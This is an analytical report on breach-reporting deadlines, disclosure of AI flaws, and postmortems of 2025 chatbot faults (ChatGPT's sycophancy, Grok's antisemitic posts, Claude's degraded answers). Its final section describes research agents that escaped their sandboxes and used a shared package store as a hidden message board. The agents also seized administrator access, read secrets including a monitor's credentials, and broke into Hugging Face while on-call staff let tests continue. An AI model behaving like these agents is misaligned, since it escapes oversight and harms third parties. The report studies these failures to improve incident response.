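Under GDPR, a firm has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2022) that a firm is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A suspicion is not enough, so the firm has some time to investigate before the 72 hours begin.

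Suppose a retailer receives a complaint on 3 March but does not recognise the data leak behind it until 23 March. If the retailer counts as having become aware only on 23 March, it could report on 26 March, 23 days after the complaint, and still meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. A regulator might object that the complaint should have been enough, and the GDPR separately requires firms to have measures for detecting breaches. But the regulator would first have to learn of the complaint, probably from the retailer's own records.

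It is also unclear who in a firm has to be aware of a breach. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained that the draft did not specify whether this meant senior management or any employee. Rasle wrote that staff in some companies deliberately delayed telling senior managers because they wrongly believed the notification period would not start until those managers knew. One consultation response cannot show how common this is, but the support worker at the retailer would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

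Firms do not need a complete account to report. The EDPB accepts notification in phases if the firm gives reasons for the delay in providing the rest. A forensic investigation can take far longer than three days, but firms cannot use that as an excuse to wait before reporting.

The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported both changes in February 2026. An extra day would matter little in a case like the retailer's, where nearly all the delay came before it became aware of the breach.

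The SEC's four-business-day disclosure period starts even later. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), it runs from the company's own finding that an incident is material, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company can know about a break-in for weeks while its lawyers and executives decide whether it is material.

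To limit this, the rule requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay". A continuing investigation is not in itself a reason to wait, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. The rule makes a narrow exception for disclosures that would endanger national security or public safety. The filing has a precise deadline, but the rule sets no number of days for the decision, which is more likely to take time.

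### The Cyber Resilience Act

The newest of the three sets of deadlines took effect on 11 September 2026, when manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU had to start reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

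A flaw triggers the duty only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission, according to the law firm Freshfields. The test for a severe incident is wider. It includes events that could affect a product's ability to protect important data or functions, even if they have not yet done so, and therefore covers some near misses.

Sending these reports to authorities does not make them public. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The team can delay sharing it on cybersecurity grounds, but the manufacturer must still meet its own deadlines.

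Under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment leaves it reasonably certain that a flaw is being exploited or a severe incident has occurred. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an independent guide, reports that the reporting website did not record this moment when it opened. The form for exploited flaws had no field for it, and the form for severe incidents recorded when the manufacturer detected the incident, which is usually earlier. The site's countdown also wrongly set the second deadline at 48 hours after the manufacturer filed its warning, instead of 72 hours after awareness. A manufacturer that filed its warning two hours after becoming aware would therefore see a deadline 22 hours too early.

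ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade on 4 November 2026, which may have corrected some of this. In the meantime, the guide advises manufacturers to record when the assessment ended and who made the decision. Without that record, a regulator could not easily check whether a report arrived within 24 hours.

### Uber's concealed breach

All three rules rely on firms to classify events honestly, and the ride-hailing company Uber did not. In November 2016, two hackers told Uber they had taken its data, and demanded money. The data covered about 57 million passengers and drivers and included about 600,000 driving licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency that was investigating a previous breach at the company.

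Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. This made a theft and a ransom demand look like successful security research. Uber told neither the FTC nor the people whose data it had lost. A new chief executive publicly disclosed the breach in November 2017, about a year after the first signal.

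State laws plainly required Uber to give notice of the loss of so many licence numbers. A bug bounty covers people who look for flaws with permission and report what they find, but the two hackers had copied the data and asked for money. Uber also paid for the silence of the only outsiders who could have made the breach public.

In 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by every US state and the District of Columbia. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The case shows that relabelling an incident can be a crime, at least when a federal agency is already investigating. It gives less reassurance that such concealment will be detected, because the disclosure depended on a change of management.

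### Flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure works for ordinary vulnerabilities in an AI company's website, apps and servers, as it does at other companies. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to fit into this process. Under the OpenAI and Google reward programmes described earlier, someone who finds a serious jailbreak may be able to report it but receive no reward, or the company may move the report to another team.

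Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model can set the company a deadline, unless a contract forbids it, but it is hard to define what the company must do by then. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, and anyone can check by running the attack again. Retraining a model may only make the bad behaviour rarer. If a jailbreak worked in 60 of 100 attempts at the time of the report and works in 2 of 100 on day 90, the finder and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw still exists. They would need to agree on an acceptable failure rate at the start.

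CVSS is of little help in rating the severity of AI flaws because its base score doesn't account for how often a model misbehaves when given the same prompt. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. If the finder tells only one company, users of the other models are exposed when the details come out. These cases therefore resemble those in which CERT/CC contacts many makers at once.

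AI tools found large numbers of vulnerabilities in ordinary software in 2026. Google's own AI flaw-finder, Big Sleep, follows the same trial disclosure policy as Project Zero. Project Zero's public list contains 43 reports from the first seven months of 2026 and 64 from the next three. The list does not record how the team found each flaw, so the rise may have causes other than AI, and reports to Apple account for most of it.

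Between 25 and 28 August, Project Zero sent Apple 22 reports about software that decodes images, each with its own 90-day deadline. By 3 November Apple had closed eight of them, and the other 14 were due within about three weeks. The deadline stays the same however many other reports a maker has received, from Project Zero or anyone else.

They also suit some makers much better than others, as the reports that makers had closed by that date show:

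| Maker | Reports from 2026 closed | Days from report to fix | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType (free software for displaying fonts) | 4 | 0–4 | 1 |
| Linux kernel | 5 | 7–31 | 26 |
| Adobe | 9 | 26–83 | 42 |
| Apple | 11 | 20–73 | 60 |
| Samsung | 10 | 36–94 | 76 |
| Imagination (graphics chips) | 4 | 84–101 | 85.5 |

These figures leave out reports that are still open, so the true times are probably longer, especially for Apple. FreeType's volunteers needed far less than 90 days to handle four reports, but 90 days might not be enough for four hundred, and a small project cannot hire staff to deal with a sudden rise in reports.

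That is an argument for longer deadlines, or for finders to send the most serious reports first. But Project Zero's original case for deadlines was that attackers often find the same flaws as researchers, and attackers have AI tools too. If a flaw is easy to find, a maker that takes 120 days to fix it instead of 90 gives attackers another month to find it.

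## Faults in public chatbots in 2025: ChatGPT, Grok and Claude

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each explained a fault in a chatbot that the public was already using. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot, Grok, replies to people's posts on X, the social network Musk also owns. No outside finder had set any of the three a deadline, so each chose when to publish. These are the six dates, from the companies' own accounts and press reports:

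| Date | ChatGPT's flattery | Grok's antisemitic posts (Pacific time) | Claude's degraded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 24 April | 7 July, 11 p.m., according to xAI | 5 August |
| First signal | Before release, from testers | Morning of 8 July | August; complaints were widespread by the end of the month |
| Declaration | 27 April | 8 July, by 3:13 p.m. | 1–7 September |
| Containment | 27–29 April | 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | By 12 September |
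| Notification | By 29 April | 8 July, about 4 p.m. | 9 September |
| Publication | 29 April (short), 2 May (full) | 11 July | 17 September |

Anthropic announced that it had opened an incident. OpenAI and xAI never said when they declared one, so the table gives the time by which each was clearly treating the fault as an incident.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

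The fault arose in training, when OpenAI rates a model's responses to sample prompts and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

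Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version, and their ratings, preferences and usage also looked good compared with those for the old one. OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with the model, in what it calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

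OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who tried it had liked it. A week later, it called this "the wrong call". None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before a launch tracked sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to support them. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

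The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to judge it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on that test whether it is helpful or merely flattering.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation carried in Khaleej Times, reports a more specific warning about the new version, which staff called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. The A/B test had shown that users were more likely to come back to HH daily. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.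 The Decoder, a news site, says the investigation found that managers approved the release to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says it trusted users' positive response, which may be a more favourable description of the same decision.

OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release, which is quick for a fault with no error code, though the testers had given their warning before the release.

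The onset may also have been earlier than the table suggests. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version OpenAI restored in April dated from March, and The Decoder reports that it also had sycophancy problems. If the emails were symptoms of the same fault, the rollback fixed only the worst of it. The April update was easier to treat as an incident because it had a release date and OpenAI could go back to an earlier version.

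OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised better training, broader evaluations and more control for users, but did not commit to blocking any future launch. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

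In the second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and listed hallucination (invented facts), deception, reliability and personality. It said it would act on testers' judgement or indirect measurements even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. It did not specify who could block a launch or how much unease among testers would be enough. In April, testers had raised doubts through the normal process, but the company went ahead anyway.

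### Grok's antisemitic posts

People could recognise the fault in Grok without an evaluation. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. Users shared the posts, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, ran a brief test and condemned the results. X removed posts after complaints from users and the ADL, according to Reuters' *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints* (2025).

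Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the surrounding software added old instructions to Grok's prompt. One told the model not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so when a thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to add more. xAI identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions.

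The company switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the change. It did not say who made that decision. Staff had seen the bad responses that morning and started investigating at once, so Grok kept replying for at least three hours during the investigation. They needed to investigate to repair Grok, but they could have switched it off without knowing the cause. Google's and PagerDuty's rules for declaring an incident early are partly meant to separate shutting a system off from investigating the fault.

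xAI gave slightly different accounts of how it learned of the problem. A post on Grok's account that evening referred to the company "being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping it find faults quickly. In the later explanation, xAI said that its own staff had "observed undesired responses". In either case the evidence was a series of posts that anyone could read.

Two months earlier, in May, Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company then promised to review every change to the prompt and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The July fault began late at night, but xAI reported noticing it only in the morning, and its explanation did not mention the team. The promised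 review of prompt changes might not have helped either, because the old instructions came in through other code.

When the fault began is also in doubt. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that on 5 July, two days before the software change, Grok posted that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had instructed Grok that same weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council said that Grok had already used one antisemitic catchphrase hundreds of times, and blamed the weekend's instructions. The 5 July post alone is weak evidence that the fault began earlier, since a chatbot may repeat a stereotype without any recent change to its prompt. But if Reichlin-Melnick is right, xAI's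 16 hours cover only the most extreme part of the fault.

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published a fuller explanation and an apology late on Friday 11 July, four days after the date it gave for the start of the fault.

Grok's next major fault shows that publicity alone does not make a company declare an incident quickly. Around the end of 2025, people began using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. X took nearly a week to respond officially and then blamed the users who had requested the images, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). xAI announced a technical block on 14 January (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026), more than two weeks after the backlash began. The harmful output was as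 visible as in July, but this time the company at first classed it as misuse by customers and not as a fault in Grok.

### Claude's degraded answers

Anthropic's fault was much harder to see. Claude kept working in August 2025, but some of its answers got worse. Three separate bugs in the systems that run the models were responsible:

| Bug | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
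| Misconfigured servers | Odd characters or broken code in the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | The software that picks each next word sometimes made a poor choice | Haiku 3.5 and some requests to other models, about 26 August to 5 September |

The routing error affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 for most of August, and the share rose from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

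Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the bugs. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different machines, so no single test result pointed to a cause. Average scores can also hide small faults. Suppose an evaluation uses 1,000 randomly chosen questions and a healthy model answers 80% correctly. Chance alone will typically move the score by about 1.3 percentage points, while a bug that halves the success rate on 1% of requests lowers it by only 0.4 points. A bug affecting 16% of requests would cause a noticeable drop of 6.4 points, but only if the test's requests went to the faulty servers at the right time.

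A programmer who relies on Claude all day may notice that it has started writing broken code, regardless of its average performance. By late August, developers were sharing examples widely on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic at first took the reports for normal variation in performance. This was reasonable, because people get bad answers every day from a model that is working normally, and some will always suspect that the company has changed it. The complaints also described several different problems, because there were three bugs.

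Many users correctly noticed that Claude's answers had got worse, but they wrongly suspected that Anthropic was weakening its models to save computing power, which the company firmly denied. Complaints often combine an observation with a theory, and staff who know the theory is false may discount the observation too.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, gives most of the later dates. The company opened an incident in the first week of September and announced it just after midnight GMT on 9 September, after fixing two bugs. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. By 12 September it had found the root causes and put remedies in place, and on 17 September it published a technical postmortem.

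Customers received the notice 35 days after onset and the postmortem 43 days after onset. Some heard a little sooner, because Anthropic had already reported a fault affecting Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison (2025) noted, and that length fits the dates of the server misconfiguration. Most of the delay came in the four weeks before Anthropic declared an incident, after which it found all the causes in less than two weeks.

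Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, and was relying on more evaluations to make up for it. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, but unit tests would not help with a fault like ChatGPT's flattery, where every piece of code did what its programmers intended.

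### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline in quality, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes; the underlying models had not changed.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, so that the model reasoned for less time before answering | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
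| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions; a bug made this happen on every turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, almost immediately after the first change. It published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the faults began. The company again had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the faults.

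Anthropic employees were often using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated changes, one an internal experiment, also hid the reasoning bug. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction to write less. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only during its investigation, after users had complained. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the instruction.

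The lower default effort setting raises the question of what counts as an incident. Anthropic chose it deliberately to shorten long waits, and told users about it in the product. The software worked as intended, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect, and an engineer could reasonably have treated the complaints as disagreement with a product decision. Anthropic added notices showing people how to change the setting, but most kept the default, which a company could easily mistake for approval. Anthropic later called the setting "the wrong tradeoff".

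One customer, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic identified, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim. An audit like this is much harder to attribute to normal variation than a run of angry posts. InfoQ also notes that some users had felt "gaslit" by an initial response implying that nothing was wrong.

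### Where the first signal came from

The first signal was not a metric in any of these cases. With ChatGPT, it was the judgement of OpenAI employees, which the main metric contradicted. With Grok, it was public posts, which xAI's staff and X's users could see at the same time. With Claude in 2025, and again with Claude Code, it was customers' complaints, while Anthropic's evaluations looked normal.

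A smaller case from OpenAI followed the same course. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this with bugs that show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training metric. OpenAI began an investigation after users complained that the model was overly familiar, and a safety researcher who kept running into the two words suggested including them, according to Gizmodo. The company ran a simple count of the words only after this, and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common.

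The public exposed Grok's faults quickly and Claude's slowly, largely because of who could see the harm. Bystanders could see Grok's replies and share them, and they had no reason to like them. Usually only the user sees a ChatGPT conversation, and a user who enjoys being flattered may give it a thumbs-up. Claude's customers could see that an answer was bad, but each saw only a few of the answers, and only Anthropic could have combined them.

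The most useful complaints were specific. Anthropic credited its 2026 repairs to people who used the product's feedback command or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. A company may learn from a rise in complaints that something is wrong, but its engineers need an example to find out what. One Claude Code user pointed out that automated work delays complaints, because a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

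These cases make metrics look worse at detecting faults than they are, since monitors apparently caught most of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services. When a company finds a bad update in testing before release, it can fix the problem quietly and has little reason to publish a postmortem.

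## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, May to August 2026

The model that led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one that OpenAI used only for research, so no customer could have complained about it. The first signals were in OpenAI's own systems, and some of its staff saw them more than six weeks before the attack. The main account of what they did next is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which the company wrote under legal pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

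The agents ran in sandboxes. Many had no internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy of the store, and many agents shared one login to it, so an agent could leave a file there for others to find. The store could also reach the internet. Agents came to use it to exchange messages and to reach the internet from their sandboxes.

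Most of the July activity took place during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products. The research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Who at OpenAI knew, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
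| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | No one |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet from sandboxes that should have prevented it | An internal team sees some of this |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents take administrator control of the package store | No one |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call response staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
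| 4 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the package store | Responders, after an alert on 5 July |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident | Responders and the leaders in charge of incidents |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | The same people, presumably |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents are back on the internet | No one |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No one |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI learns of it, but not of its own part in it |
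| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Security staff |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders start shutting down the tests | Security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | Security staff, who inform Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes | Everyone |

The gaps between these dates vary enormously:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's observation | OpenAI opens a security incident | About 40 days |
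| Internal team's observation | Publication | About 56 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Break-in at Hugging Face begins | 14 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Publication | 24 days |
| Break-in begins | OpenAI finds the link | 9 days |
| Alert of 19 July | First shutdowns | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI finds the link | Publication | 1 day |

OpenAI published a day after learning that its models were responsible. The delay from the start of the incident depends on which event counts as the incident. Publication came 10 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, 56 days after the agents escaped from their sandboxes, and 70 days after the first unauthorised message.

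The post of 21 July mentioned neither the May observation nor the June alert. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. Its report of 26 August, published 92 days after the internal team's observation, set out what its staff had known.

### An observation in late May

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what it concluded, whom it told, or whether anyone on it could have stopped a training run. OpenAI mentions no incident before July, so apparently nobody had classified the observation as something that required a response.

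There are innocent explanations for this. OpenAI's rules on internet access varied between runs, and some agents were allowed to use it through a controlled route, so an agent being online was not alarming in itself. The messages also began modestly. In the 12 May message, an agent asked whether another agent could upload a file that a training task required but had not supplied.

OpenAI's researchers deal constantly with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. An agent that asks others for help might have looked like another case. A training team can respond to reward hacking by fixing the task, without calling the security team.

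The delay mattered because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack, while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. If the team's observation had led OpenAI to declare an incident in May, it could have closed both before the model had weeks of practice using them. That might not have been enough, because OpenAI was deliberately training the model to be persistent and to collaborate.

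Nobody has explained publicly why the people who knew did not reach the security leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June warnings but does not explain why they went no higher. In a blog post that accompanied its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted to weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs", but did not describe them in any detail.

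### The decision of 27 June

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool detected something probing OpenAI's research network for machines it could connect to. This time the evidence reached people whose job was to respond, and they traced the probing to an ExploitGym test. They found that the test's agents were using the package store to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call response staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

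OpenAI describes this decision in one sentence, without giving the staff's reasons, a severity level, or the name or role of whoever received the advice. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final say, perhaps the researchers running the test, but OpenAI does not confirm this. It also does not say whether the responders knew that another team had seen the same message board a month earlier.

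The most likely reason is that agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack, so responders may have considered the alert explained once they traced it to the test. But ExploitGym gives each agent a particular piece of software to attack, and OpenAI's network was not part of the task, so correctly identifying the source of the activity did not show that the activity was allowed.

The staff also seem to have missed a more serious breach, in which the agents had taken administrator control of the package store the previous evening. The agents kept that control for another eight days. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from tests that OpenAI started later. But declaring an incident would probably have led someone to inspect the package store, and when responders inspected it on 5 July, they found the unauthorised account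 the same day. Under PagerDuty's rule that anyone who is unsure should trigger the response, the staff would not have needed to know how serious the activity was.

### A declared incident with too narrow a scope

OpenAI declared an incident before the attack on Hugging Face, but only after the package store had crashed. The outage led to a declaration within about a day, whereas 40 days of forbidden internet access and attempts to move through the network had not led to one. Software companies have spent decades building monitors and procedures for outages, and far less time on agents that leave their sandboxes.

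Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control, took the store offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the flaw that the agents had used and reported it to JFrog on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had used the rebuilt store to reach the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old one as a side effect.

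The event was labelled a "security incident", and responders treated it as a software compromise. They repaired the software, but the models still had the same tendencies and OpenAI was about to give them the same tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the event had been labelled a failure to contain the models, people might have asked why the models kept breaking out, and whether it was safe to restart before anyone knew.

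OpenAI says the message board's existence and the messages' significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen an agent using it in May. The information was already in the company, partly within the same response organisation, but did not reach the people who decided what the incident covered. OpenAI has not named whoever approved the restart. It has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve its restart, as part of a new escalation protocol.

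Automated monitors might have alerted OpenAI sooner. The company already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent that declined to join in called it "clearly infrastructure hacking". But the estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack and improving its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. Somebody would also have had to act on the page. On 27 June an alert had reached the right staff, but the test had continued.

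### How two investigations became one

The agents broke into Hugging Face between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws that Hugging Face did not know about. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, five days after it began. The company had also reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and states that the company did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face therefore declared the incident without that fact, the most important one about it, which only OpenAI could have supplied.

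On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. Twelve days earlier OpenAI had opened an incident about agents that had taken over part of its research systems, but apparently nobody connected that incident with the Hugging Face breach. The staff who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the earlier incident, or may have considered it closed.

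The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, or 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its offices. It concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the chain of events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents did much of their worst damage inside OpenAI:

- at 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert;
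- at 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine;
- at 16:48 they created a new administrator account.

OpenAI says it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert", which suggests that the investigation took most of the five and a half hours. The harm continued while staff looked for the cause, as it had with Grok in 2025.

Full containment took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version running. Any of 19, 20, 23 or 29 July is therefore a defensible containment date.

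The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account at an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, so the credentials in the files were ones that Hugging Face's attacker had taken. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

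In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls the request to revoke credentials his favourite detail. The request also shows how much depended on chance. The agents' later activity on OpenAI's network, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned it was responsible until Hugging Face recognised the network name. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first found that name, or whether Hugging Face knew whose network it was.

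OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on 19 July but misleading about the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the technical report that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

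OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found out and told the public the next day. On 23 July, The National (2026) reported that OpenAI had not answered the newspaper's questions about whether it had notified federal authorities, and that the FBI had declined to comment.

### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report.

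The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many joined even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

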